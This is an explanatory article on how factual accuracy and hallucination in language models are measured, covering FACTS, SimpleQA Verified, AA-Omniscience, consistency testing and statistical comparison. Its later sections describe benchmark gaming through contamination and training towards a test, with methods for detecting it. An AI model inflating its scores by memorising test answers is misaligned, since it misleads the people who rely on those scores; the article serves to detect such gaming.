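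On FACTS Parametric, GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 16.4% wrongly, and abstained on the rest, so only about half of its attempts were right. This is far below the 97% claim-level precision, largely because an examiner chooses the facts in a short-question test, whereas the model chooses them in its own writing. The benchmark kept only questions that five other models had failed. A model writing about a musician can mention the famous album and leave out the harmonica player without lowering its precision. Claim-level precision therefore measures how reliable a model is on what it chooses to write, while a short-question test measures how much it can recall on demand.

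A fixed list of questions covers only what someone thought to ask, so it could not cover what each model tends to write about. The three models chose such different subjects that only 7.3% of all the subjects in equal-sized collections appeared in all three.

The low rate of contradicted claims may understate how often the model is wrong, because some unresolved claims may also be false. The share of GPT-5 mini's claims that were supported fell from 94.0% for subjects one link away from Vannevar Bush to 56.0% for those six links away. Unresolved claims rose from 4% to 43%, while contradicted ones never exceeded 2%. Saeed and Razniewski infer that the model doesn't state more falsehoods about remote subjects and that there is just less evidence to check its claims against. Their shorter companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), is more cautious and says that an unresolved claim may be either obscure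 knowledge or a plausible hallucination.

The cautious reading fits better with models' known difficulty with rare facts. The audit shows only that between 1% and 32% of the claims about subjects in Wikipedia are false. The true figure is probably well below 32%. For example, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and left six unresolved, but other websites supported five of those six. In general, though, other websites didn't resolve most of the uncertain claims. When Saeed and Razniewski checked the random sample against 133 selected web domains instead of Wikipedia, 42.8% of the claims remained unresolved.

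The grader also adds some uncertainty. In a balanced sample of 99 claims, the grader marked 33 as contradicted and a human annotator marked 24. The human agreed with 88 to 94% of the grader's other verdicts. Those other verdicts make up nearly all of the audit, so if the grader had missed a contradiction in 2% of them, the share of contradicted claims would more than double.

What helps a model answer short questions may not help it write long answers. Thinking raises accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, but when Saeed and Razniewski raised GPT-5 mini's reasoning setting from minimal to low, the precision of its articles fell under all four combinations of prompts they tried. With the simplest combination, it fell from 94.7% to 90.7%. They attribute the drop to additional, more speculative detail. Thinking can help a model find a single fact, but when the model is writing an article, it can also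 lead the model to add more claims.

### The same models on four kinds of task

The FACTS suite tests the same 15 models on questions from memory, questions with a search tool, requests about a supplied document and questions about images. The latest full comparison (Cheng and colleagues, December 2025) covers models that their makers have since replaced, but it can still show whether models that do well on one of these tests also do well on the others.

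| Model | Memory | Search | Documents | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% | 46.9% |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% | 54.7% | 25.7% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 60.0% | 69.9% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% |
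| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% | 41.5% |

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse. Across all 15 models, the correlation with the memory ranking is 0.23 for search, 0.28 for documents and 0.54 for images. With so few models, anything below about 0.5 could easily be chance. The correlation is highest for images, perhaps because many of those questions also require stored facts. In one, the model must identify a pictured locomotive and say when it was introduced.

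Memory scores correlate only weakly with search scores, partly because of how the Google team chose the questions. They removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, and used Gemini models to filter two of the four groups of questions further. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last on the search test and Gemini 2.5 Pro third from last, as we would expect if the filtering penalised them. Without these two models, the correlation between memory and search scores rises from 0.23 to 0.47.

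A model's share of wrong answers from memory only weakly predicts its share with search (rank correlation 0.32). From memory, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more questions wrongly than GPT-4.1 (55.5% against 44.7%), but with search it answered far fewer wrongly (9.9% against 31.7%). How often models abstain is much more consistent across the two tests, with a correlation of 0.79. Claude models and GPT-5 mini left many questions blank on both, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 left few. A short-question test therefore seems to predict how often a model will attempt an answer in other settings better than how often it will be wrong there.

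### Hallucination about a supplied document

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard (2025)* introduced the document test, which asks for long responses based only on a text in the prompt. The texts are up to 32,000 tokens long and come from fields such as finance, medicine and law. A typical request is to summarise a French hospital's study of pregnancy outcomes in women over 40.

A SimpleQA question comes with no text to misrepresent, so it can't detect unfaithful summaries, the most common kind of error that short questions miss. Stored knowledge may even cause such errors. A model that knows more about pregnancy can add more true statements that aren't in the study, and each one breaks the instruction to use only the text. This could help explain why o3 came fourth on memory and fourteenth on documents. Other explanations are possible, since the document test also requires a response to do what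 the user asked.

Progress on one skill can hide a decline in another. Google DeepMind announced that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the memory test and 55% fewer on the search test. On the document test, Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 31.0%, up from 25.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Someone choosing a model to summarise contracts by its SimpleQA Verified score would have picked the newer model, although the older one was better at keeping to what a document says.

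The image test uses a stricter definition of accuracy. A response must include the essential facts and must not contradict the image, the reference facts or common knowledge. One model described a mural by the artist Kay Rosen completely but failed because it said the black signature was white. Every model passed fewer than half the questions. GPT-5 mini had the highest share of responses without a contradiction (65.1%), although it was second from last on the memory test.

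### Other errors that short questions miss

An academic reference combines several facts, such as the title, names and year, and all of them must be right. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each of four parts right, independently, it will produce a fully correct reference only 41% of the time. SimpleQA asks for one fact at a time. In the test of references mentioned earlier, even a very large model did far worse on an obscure topic than on a popular one, so a model that cites famous papers correctly may still invent others.

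Models usually do better on facts that appear often in training text, but a popular misconception can appear there more often than its correction. TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2022, tests models on such misconceptions. SimpleQA's questions are mostly about facts so obscure that few people have any belief about them, so a high score is weak evidence that a model avoids repeating common myths.

SimpleQA also can't show whether a model detects false premises, because every question in it has an answer. A good model asked when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize would reply that he won only one. Google DeepMind researchers found that failures on such questions were among those users most often shared online after new models appeared. A model that treats every question as answerable could do well on SimpleQA but badly on questions with false premises.

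Results in English may not carry over to other languages and cultures. Even on Chinese SimpleQA, the model with the highest overall score did much worse than other models on Chinese culture. Errors are also harder to find on subjects that English sources cover poorly. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote articles in English about Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, Wikipedia neither confirmed nor refuted 35.1% of the claims, the highest share for any of the three main topics that Saeed and Razniewski studied.

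### Right once or right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single attempt. Suppose one model always answers the same half of the questions correctly, and another has a 50% chance on every question. Both score 50%. If each question is asked four times and counts only when all four answers are right, the first model still scores 50%, but the second scores about 6%. Bang and colleagues note that SimpleQA scores vary little from run to run, but this doesn't show that a model gets the same questions right each time, because over thousands of questions the second model's total would be stable too.

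In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that measures consistency directly, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge, arranged in 136 families of four closely related tasks. In one prompt, the model is shown several coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Under the strict rule, a model passes a family only if it solves all four prompts on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

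The leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4% of the families under this strict rule. Under a lenient rule that required only one success in repeated attempts, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Kelly and colleagues also compared 12 representative models, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. These models differed much more in how reliably they did the tasks than in whether they could do them at all. Their scores ranged from 98.5% to 100% under the lenient rule and from 18.6% to 92.4% under the strict one.

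Single-attempt scores showed little of this difference. The top five models got 96 to 98% of prompts right on one attempt but passed an average of 85.8% of families under the strict rule. If their errors had been spread evenly and independently, a model with 98% would have passed 72% of the families (0.98¹⁶), and one with 96% would have passed 52%. The models did better because their errors clustered in certain families. All five also scored 100% under the lenient rule, so they sometimes succeeded even in the difficult families. A user who gets one right answer on such a task has therefore learned little about whether the next attempt will succeed.

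These figures don't transfer directly to factual questions. Only 228 of the prompts are text-only, and Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, attributes 73% of the wrong answers to visual mistakes, most often misjudged positions and miscounted objects. The tasks also aren't a fair sample of easy ones, because Kelly and colleagues started each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts. This favours tasks on which models are inconsistent.

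The method would suit short factual questions, though. Asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday only once, for example, would not have revealed that its answer changes each time. Repeating every question would separate facts that a model always recalls from those it recalls only sometimes. It would also expose errors that never vary, which a user can't detect by asking again.

### What memory contributes when a model can search

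A model with a search tool still has to decide whether to search and what to search for. Jackson and colleagues use the acronym "MCP" to show how the choice of search terms can go wrong. A model that knows the field will search for "Model Context Protocol", a standard for connecting models to tools, but one that doesn't might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and return a well-sourced answer about the wrong subject.

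The evidence that models with more stored knowledge search less is weak. In the FACTS search test, where every model used the same search engine, models averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question. Those with better memory scores tended to search less, but the rank correlation is only −0.34. Gemini 3 Pro fits this pattern best, with the highest scores on both memory and search and an average of only 3.39 searches per question. Grok 4 Fast had the lowest memory score and searched the most, averaging 4.74 searches per question, and its search score was a middling 67.3%.

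Few searches can also mean that a model stopped too early. Apart from Gemini 3 Pro, the four models that searched least were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which also had the four lowest scores on the search test. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second on memory, so it may have relied on stored knowledge when it should have searched more, but the filtering with Gemini models could also explain its low score.

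A model's decision about whether to search depends on how well it can judge its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which search agents looked up far more than they needed to, apparently because they couldn't identify which questions they could already answer. The model in the earlier example is 90% confident on 50 questions and 30% confident on the other 50. If it searched only on the second group, and search always found the answer, it would get 95 of the 100 questions right with 50 searches. A model that was 60% confident on every question would have no basis for choosing which ones to search on. If it searched on a random half, it would get 80 right, and it would need more searches to do better.

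The same awareness matters after the search, because a retrieved page may be wrong or about something else, as GPT-3's passage about Pierre was. Having sources isn't enough by itself. Saeed and Razniewski compared articles written from memory with articles in Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of the claims from memory and 79.1% of Grokipedia's, even though Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's. xAI hasn't disclosed how it produces Grokipedia's articles. They are more than three times as long as the ones from memory, so they may contain more detail that Wikipedia lacks.

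Tests that grade only the final answer can't show whether a model had good reason to search. Yona and colleagues propose penalising a model for looking up facts it can already recall and for accepting a source that conflicts with something it recalls reliably, even when its answer is right. A test that applied these penalties would have to establish what each model can recall without search, and short factual questions are a practical way to do that.

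## Whether rising scores show real progress

Scores on short factual questions have risen steeply since 2024, but the gains were measured on several tests, and scores from different tests or editions aren't directly comparable.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 2024 | GPT-4o | 38.2% accuracy |
| SimpleQA Verified | 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% accuracy |
| SimpleQA Verified | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 72.1% accuracy |
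| AA-Omniscience, first edition | November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Net score 4.8 |
| AA-Omniscience, first edition | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Net score 13 |
| AA-Omniscience, first edition | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Net score 33 |
| AA-Omniscience, first edition | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Net score 43 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Net score 67 |

The highest net score was 4.8 when Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis now ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on the benchmark's second edition.

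Haas and colleagues tested GPT-4o on SimpleQA Verified as well as the original SimpleQA, and its accuracy on the newer test was 34.4%. Accuracy on that test roughly doubled between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, although a few points of the gain may come from the penalty for filter models. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-6 Astra scored 43 on the first edition and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on the second. Most models score lower on the second edition, so if GPT-6 Astra does too, Claude Fable 5.2 leads it there by more than 24 points.

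### What can raise a score

A model can score higher without knowing more than its predecessor. Each possible cause of a higher score affects the three grades differently, though several of these effects are similar.

| Cause | Accuracy | Attempted accuracy | Abstention | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More facts stored | Up | Usually up | Usually down | Storage test, such as WikiProfile, on both models |
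| Better recall | Up | Usually up | Usually down | Direct questions about facts both models have stored |
| More thinking | Usually up | Varies | Varies | Same model at different thinking settings |
| More guessing | Slightly up | Usually down | Down | Both models told to answer everything |
| Less guessing | Slightly down | Usually up | Up | Both models told to answer everything |
| Test answers in the training data | Up | Up | Usually down | Unpublished questions of the same kind |
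| Training aimed at this kind of question | Up | Usually up | Varies | Questions about other facts and in other formats |
| Search | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near zero | Same model with search off |
| Changed test or grader | Either way | Either way | Either way | Both models on one version with one grader |

More stored facts, better recall and leaked answers all tend to produce more right answers and fewer wrong ones or blanks. Web search has the same effect when a model uses it only occasionally. The three grades can't separate these causes, so testers need a further experiment. Search can also expose a model to the test's answers, because it sometimes turns up a copy of a benchmark that includes them.

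Guessing is easier to recognise. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues measured an accuracy of 51.6% for OpenAI's o3 and 50.9% for the later GPT-5. But GPT-5 left 5.4% of the questions blank, while o3 left only 0.7%. Of the questions they answered, GPT-5 got 53.8% right and o3 got 52.0%. If GPT-5 had answered as often as o3 and got 15% of the extra answers right, their overall accuracy would have been the same. These results give little reason to think that either model recalls more than the other.

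Making every model guess is the simplest way to keep differences in how often models guess from affecting a comparison. Epoch AI, a research organisation that does its own runs of the test by Haas and colleagues, began doing this on 27 August 2026. After each question, it now tells the model "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. Epoch AI chose the wording after trying nine instructions, and the question with no instruction, on 12 models.

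The change in prompt mattered most for models that often declined to answer. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, so its accuracy could not exceed 18% however much it knew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI withdrew the old scores because readers comparing old and new Claude scores could have mistaken the effect of the prompt for new knowledge.

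Instructing a model to always guess hides whether it would normally answer "I don't know." A tester who wants to measure both knowledge and caution needs to run the questions with and without that instruction.

### Learning the fact and learning the test

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is harder to define for factual questions than for most tests. A mathematics problem written for a benchmark may exist nowhere else, but SimpleQA's facts were on public web pages before OpenAI's trainers wrote the questions. A developer can teach a model about KVOS-TV by training it on an article about *To Serve and Protect* or on the SimpleQA file. Either way, the model will name the station and get the same score.

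The 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified represent a much larger number of untested facts. A model that learned about KVOS-TV from an encyclopedia has probably also read about other television shows, so its right answer is evidence that it knows similar facts, whereas a model that learned the answers from the test file may know those 1,000 facts and few others like them. Even a small model can learn a whole test. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned learned most of 8,000 new facts, nearly twice the number of questions in SimpleQA.

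Some kinds of training fall between these cases. A developer could train a model repeatedly on the pages that SimpleQA cites but on none of its questions, which would mainly help the score. Turning all of Wikipedia into questions and answers would suit the test's format just as well, but would also make the model more useful. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" to mean that test items enter the training data, and "benchmaxxing" to mean training towards a test without them, for example by using similar questions or practising the test's answer format.

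Direct evidence of contamination on SimpleQA is thin. Epoch AI suspects that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct from Alibaba, is contaminated on SimpleQA Verified.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four public base models for leaked items from 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted the other test items it reproduced in full, including the reference answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including the misspelling "examble". It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the model's average score over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, dropping it from first to last among the four models.

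The 20 included TriviaQA but not SimpleQA, and no model reproduced more than 0.3% of TriviaQA. This is mildly reassuring about short factual questions. However, the method finds only items that a model can recite word for word, and a model can learn that the answer is KVOS-TV without being able to recite the question. The method also can't detect questions that a developer adds after pretraining.

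*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of leaked answers by deliberately training models on them. The experiment used 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values and an arbitrary key that determined which value was right. The task gave no way to work out the value from the key, so a model had to know the answer or guess, as with an obscure date. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, then compared them on every task.

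The models scored about 25%, the level of chance, without the leaked answers and 3.2 to 10.7 points higher with them. The gain was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, at 3.2 to 10.3 points, and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh changed the structure of the data or code. The size of these gains depends on the training settings Singh chose, so it is a poor guide to the effect of contamination on commercial models. But the results suggest that rewording SimpleQA's questions would not reveal that a model had learned the answers, so questions about different facts are a better check.

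Wrong reference answers could also help show whether a model has learned answers from the test. Haas and colleagues corrected some of SimpleQA's answers, so a model that often gives the uncorrected versions may have learned them from the test. One such answer would prove little, because the model may have read the same mistaken web page as OpenAI's trainer. The model that gave Edinburgh Castle 2,111,532 visitors had probably not memorised the reference answer, which was 46 higher.

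Training towards a test is harder to detect than leaked answers, because no single question reveals it. A coding benchmark called MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares models' scores on the original and changed versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The paper presents the drops as a sign that models may overfit to familiar tasks, but the changed tasks may also be harder. An unusually large drop for one model would be better evidence of overfitting than a drop that all models share.

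For SimpleQA, the equivalent would be new questions about related facts, such as the founding dates of Colombian towns that the test doesn't mention. A model that did well on the original questions but much worse on the new ones would probably have trained on the test or its source pages. A model with broad training on Colombian local history should do about equally well on both.

### Public and private questions

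A more general check is to publish some of a benchmark's questions, keep the others private, and compare each model's scores on the two sets. Artificial Analysis did this with 86 models when it launched AA-Omniscience v1.1 in October 2026. Net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, and scores on the public questions averaged 0.2 points lower.

According to the benchmark's methodology page, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published with the first edition, so the second edition's public questions were newly published. The 86 models could hardly have trained on them as a public dataset. The match shows that the two sets are about equally difficult, which is a useful baseline for later comparisons, but it can't show whether any model had trained on the 600 older questions.

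An average over 86 models can also hide contamination in a single model. If one model gained 15 points on the public questions, the average difference would change by less than 0.2 points. The correlation can also miss small differences, because it mostly reflects the wide gap between weak and strong models. If net scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, a typical model's public score could still be about 4 points away from the one predicted from its private score, even with a correlation of 0.991.

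The comparison will become a real test for leaks as companies release models trained after October 2026. The number of public questions will affect how small a leak it can detect. If there are again 600, along with 2,400 private ones, the gap between public and private accuracy has a standard error of about 2.3 points for a model that scores 55%. For the gap to clearly exceed chance, a leak would have to supply about a tenth of the answers the model would otherwise miss.

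Private questions don't rule out every problem. To test a closed model, Artificial Analysis has to send the questions to the servers of the company that runs it. The company could in principle record them, although it would not receive the reference answers. Training aimed at the same kind of question would also raise public and private scores together, leaving no gap between them.

### New editions and new graders

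The second edition of AA-Omniscience has half as many questions as the first, partly because Artificial Analysis dropped the saturated ones. Most models scored lower on it, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the new set of questions rather than to any decline in the models.

A hypothetical example shows the effect. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered about 62.6% of the 6,000 questions in the first edition. If testers removed 1,500 of the questions it had answered correctly, its score would fall to about 50.1%.

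| GPT-6 Astra | All 6,000 questions | Remaining 4,500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62.6% | 50.1% |
| Wrong | 19.2% | 25.6% |
| Blank or partly correct | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Net score | 43 | 25 |
| Hallucination rate | 51% | 51% |

The net score falls by about 19 points even though the answers to the remaining questions are unchanged. Gaps between models also grow. A lead of 780 right answers is 13 points on a test of 6,000 questions but 17 points on a test of 4,500. Dropping easy questions therefore makes a test better at separating strong models, but leads on the old and new editions are not comparable.

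Removing questions that Gemini 4 Argon answered correctly can't explain why its hallucination rate fell from 15% in September to 4% on the second edition, because the rate leaves out right answers. Both tests used the "high" thinking setting and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the grading model. The questions did change, but Artificial Analysis doesn't state how much the new and corrected questions contributed to the drop, or whether Google changed the model in between.

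Corrections alone could explain the drop if about three-quarters of Argon's "wrong" answers in September were responses to faulty questions. Those questions would make up just under 6% of the first edition. That share is plausible because it falls between the 3% of SimpleQA that Wei and colleagues estimated to be faulty and the 12% that Haas and colleagues removed at one stage for conflicting sources. New questions on which Argon tends to abstain would also lower its rate. Artificial Analysis could separate these causes by comparing Argon's old and new answers to the questions that appear in both editions.

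The grader has changed too. Artificial Analysis switched from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in the first half of 2026, then to GPT-5.6 Luna in August. Gemini 3 Pro's net score rose from 13 at launch to 16 in March 2026, and the first switch may explain the difference.

When it introduced GPT-5.6 Luna, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models moved by less than a point on its Intelligence Index. However, factual scores could have changed noticeably with little effect on the index, because accuracy on AA-Omniscience then made up only 8% of it and a 5-point rise in accuracy would have added just 0.4. Artificial Analysis updated all its published results, so its current leaderboards are consistent, but older articles still contain scores from earlier graders. The 4.8 from November 2025 and the 43 from September 2026 come from different graders, although both belong to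 the first edition.

A model's rank can change within days when an index changes its tests. Pearl (2026) reported in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* that Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the Intelligence Index in fourth place in October 2026 and lost that place the following week, when Artificial Analysis updated the index. The update replaced several tests besides AA-Omniscience, which has a weight of 15%, so the fall in rank shows little about the model's factual knowledge.

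### How large a difference has to be

Even on one version of a test, part of any difference between models comes from the choice of questions. If a model's true accuracy on questions of this kind is p, its score on n randomly chosen questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 55% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and 0.6 points for the 6,000 in the first edition of AA-Omniscience. A score falls within two standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time.

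If two models have similar scores, and we treat the scores as coming from separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of either score.

| Questions | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a difference | Difference of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 2.2 points | 4.4 points |
| 3,000 | 0.9 points | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
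| 6,000 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |

This calculation usually overstates the uncertainty, because both models answer the same questions. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, so much of the luck cancels out in the difference. A paired comparison therefore uses only the questions that one model answers correctly and the other doesn't. Singh's experiment applied the same principle by comparing the two trained versions on each task.

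Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has an accuracy of 77% on AA-Omniscience v1.1 at its "high" thinking setting and 79% at "max", a difference of 60 questions out of 3,000. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the standard error of their difference is 1.1 points, so the 2-point gap could be chance. But if the model answered 150 questions correctly only at "max" and 90 only at "high", the standard error of the paired difference would be about √(150 + 90)/3,000, or 0.5 points, and the gap would be nearly four times as large. Readers can do this calculation only if the tester publishes the grades for individual questions.

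Testing two models on the same questions removes the variation that comes from the choice of questions, but other variation remains. Haas and colleagues measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified as 55.3%, while Google DeepMind later reported 54.5%. The questions were the same, so the difference must come from something else, such as randomness in the model's answers, different settings or the grader. A one-point difference between two models would be weak evidence of progress if repeated runs of one model vary by as much.

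### The effect of settings

Moving Claude Fable 5.2 from "high" to "max" gives about two more right answers and one fewer wrong answer per 100 questions.

| Thinking setting | Right | Wrong | Blank or partly correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 13% | 10% | 64 |
| Extra high | 78% | 13% | 9% | 65 |
| Max | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

The differences are small because the model is already thinking at length at the "high" setting. Switching thinking from off to on can have a much larger effect. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on AA-Omniscience by 15 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's on SimpleQA Verified by about 7. A company could therefore report a large gain by comparing its new model at the highest setting with an old one that was not thinking, even if both had stored the same facts.

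Gains from thinking are real improvements for a user who will run the model at the thinking setting used in the test and can accept the extra time and cost. They aren't evidence that a new model holds more knowledge unless the old model was tested with as much thinking. Matching the names of settings doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since "high" on one company's model may allow much more thinking than "high" on another's.

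Testers also choose settings that users may never see. Haas and colleagues ran every model with its default settings. Artificial Analysis generally sets the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to 0 for models without thinking and 0.6 for models with it, unless the developer recommends another value. At 0.6, a thinking model may answer the same question differently on a second run.

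### Explaining one large gain

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 17.6 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The difference is about eight times its standard error, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain it. Gemini 2.5 Pro already attempted 98.9% of the questions in Haas and colleagues' test, so guessing on the rest could have raised its accuracy by at most 1.1 points.

More thinking could explain part of the gain, but probably not most of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only about 7 points higher with thinking than without it, though it is a different model, so the comparison is rough.

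Leaked SimpleQA answers also probably don't explain most of the gain, because Gemini 3 Pro improved on other questions too. Its share of answers that were not correct fell by 39% on SimpleQA Verified, from 45.5% to 27.9%, and by 36% on FACTS Parametric, which has different questions, from 36.8% to 23.6%. Google published FACTS Parametric after releasing Gemini 3 Pro and keeps half of the questions private. Google built both the model and this test, but Gemini 3 Pro also ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, an independent test. It did so within days of the test's launch, too soon for its training data to have included the published questions.

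Most of the gain therefore seems to reflect facts that Gemini 3 Pro can produce but Gemini 2.5 Pro can't. The scores don't show whether the newer model stored more facts or became better at recalling them. To find out, testers would need to run both models on the same storage test.

Scores on the first edition of AA-Omniscience rose for more than one reason. Google's gain between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon came entirely from fewer wrong answers, while OpenAI's gain between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra also included 19 more right answers per 100 questions.

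### What a report of progress should contain

Anyone who reports a gain should publish the share of right, wrong and unattempted answers for both the old and new models. They should also state the thinking settings, the prompt, the version of the test, the grading model and any tools the models could use. Artificial Analysis provides most of this for Claude Fable 5.2, and the rest can be calculated from its figures.

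| Item | Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|
| Grades | 79% right, about 12% wrong, about 9% blank or partly correct |
| Standard error | 0.7 points for accuracy, 1.2 for the net score |
| Thinking setting | Max |
| Attempts per question | One |
| Edition | v1.1, with 3,000 questions |
| Grading model | GPT-5.6 Luna, medium setting |
| Tools | None |

Testers should report results on unpublished questions separately for each model, because an average over many models can hide one that was trained on the public set. Grades for individual questions would allow paired comparisons. For private questions, testers can publish these grades under code numbers without revealing the text.

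The older model's result should come from a new run under the same conditions, because a score copied from its launch announcement may reflect a different prompt, grader or edition of the benchmark. If the older model is no longer available, testers can apply the new grader to its old answers, provided they saved them and the questions are the same.
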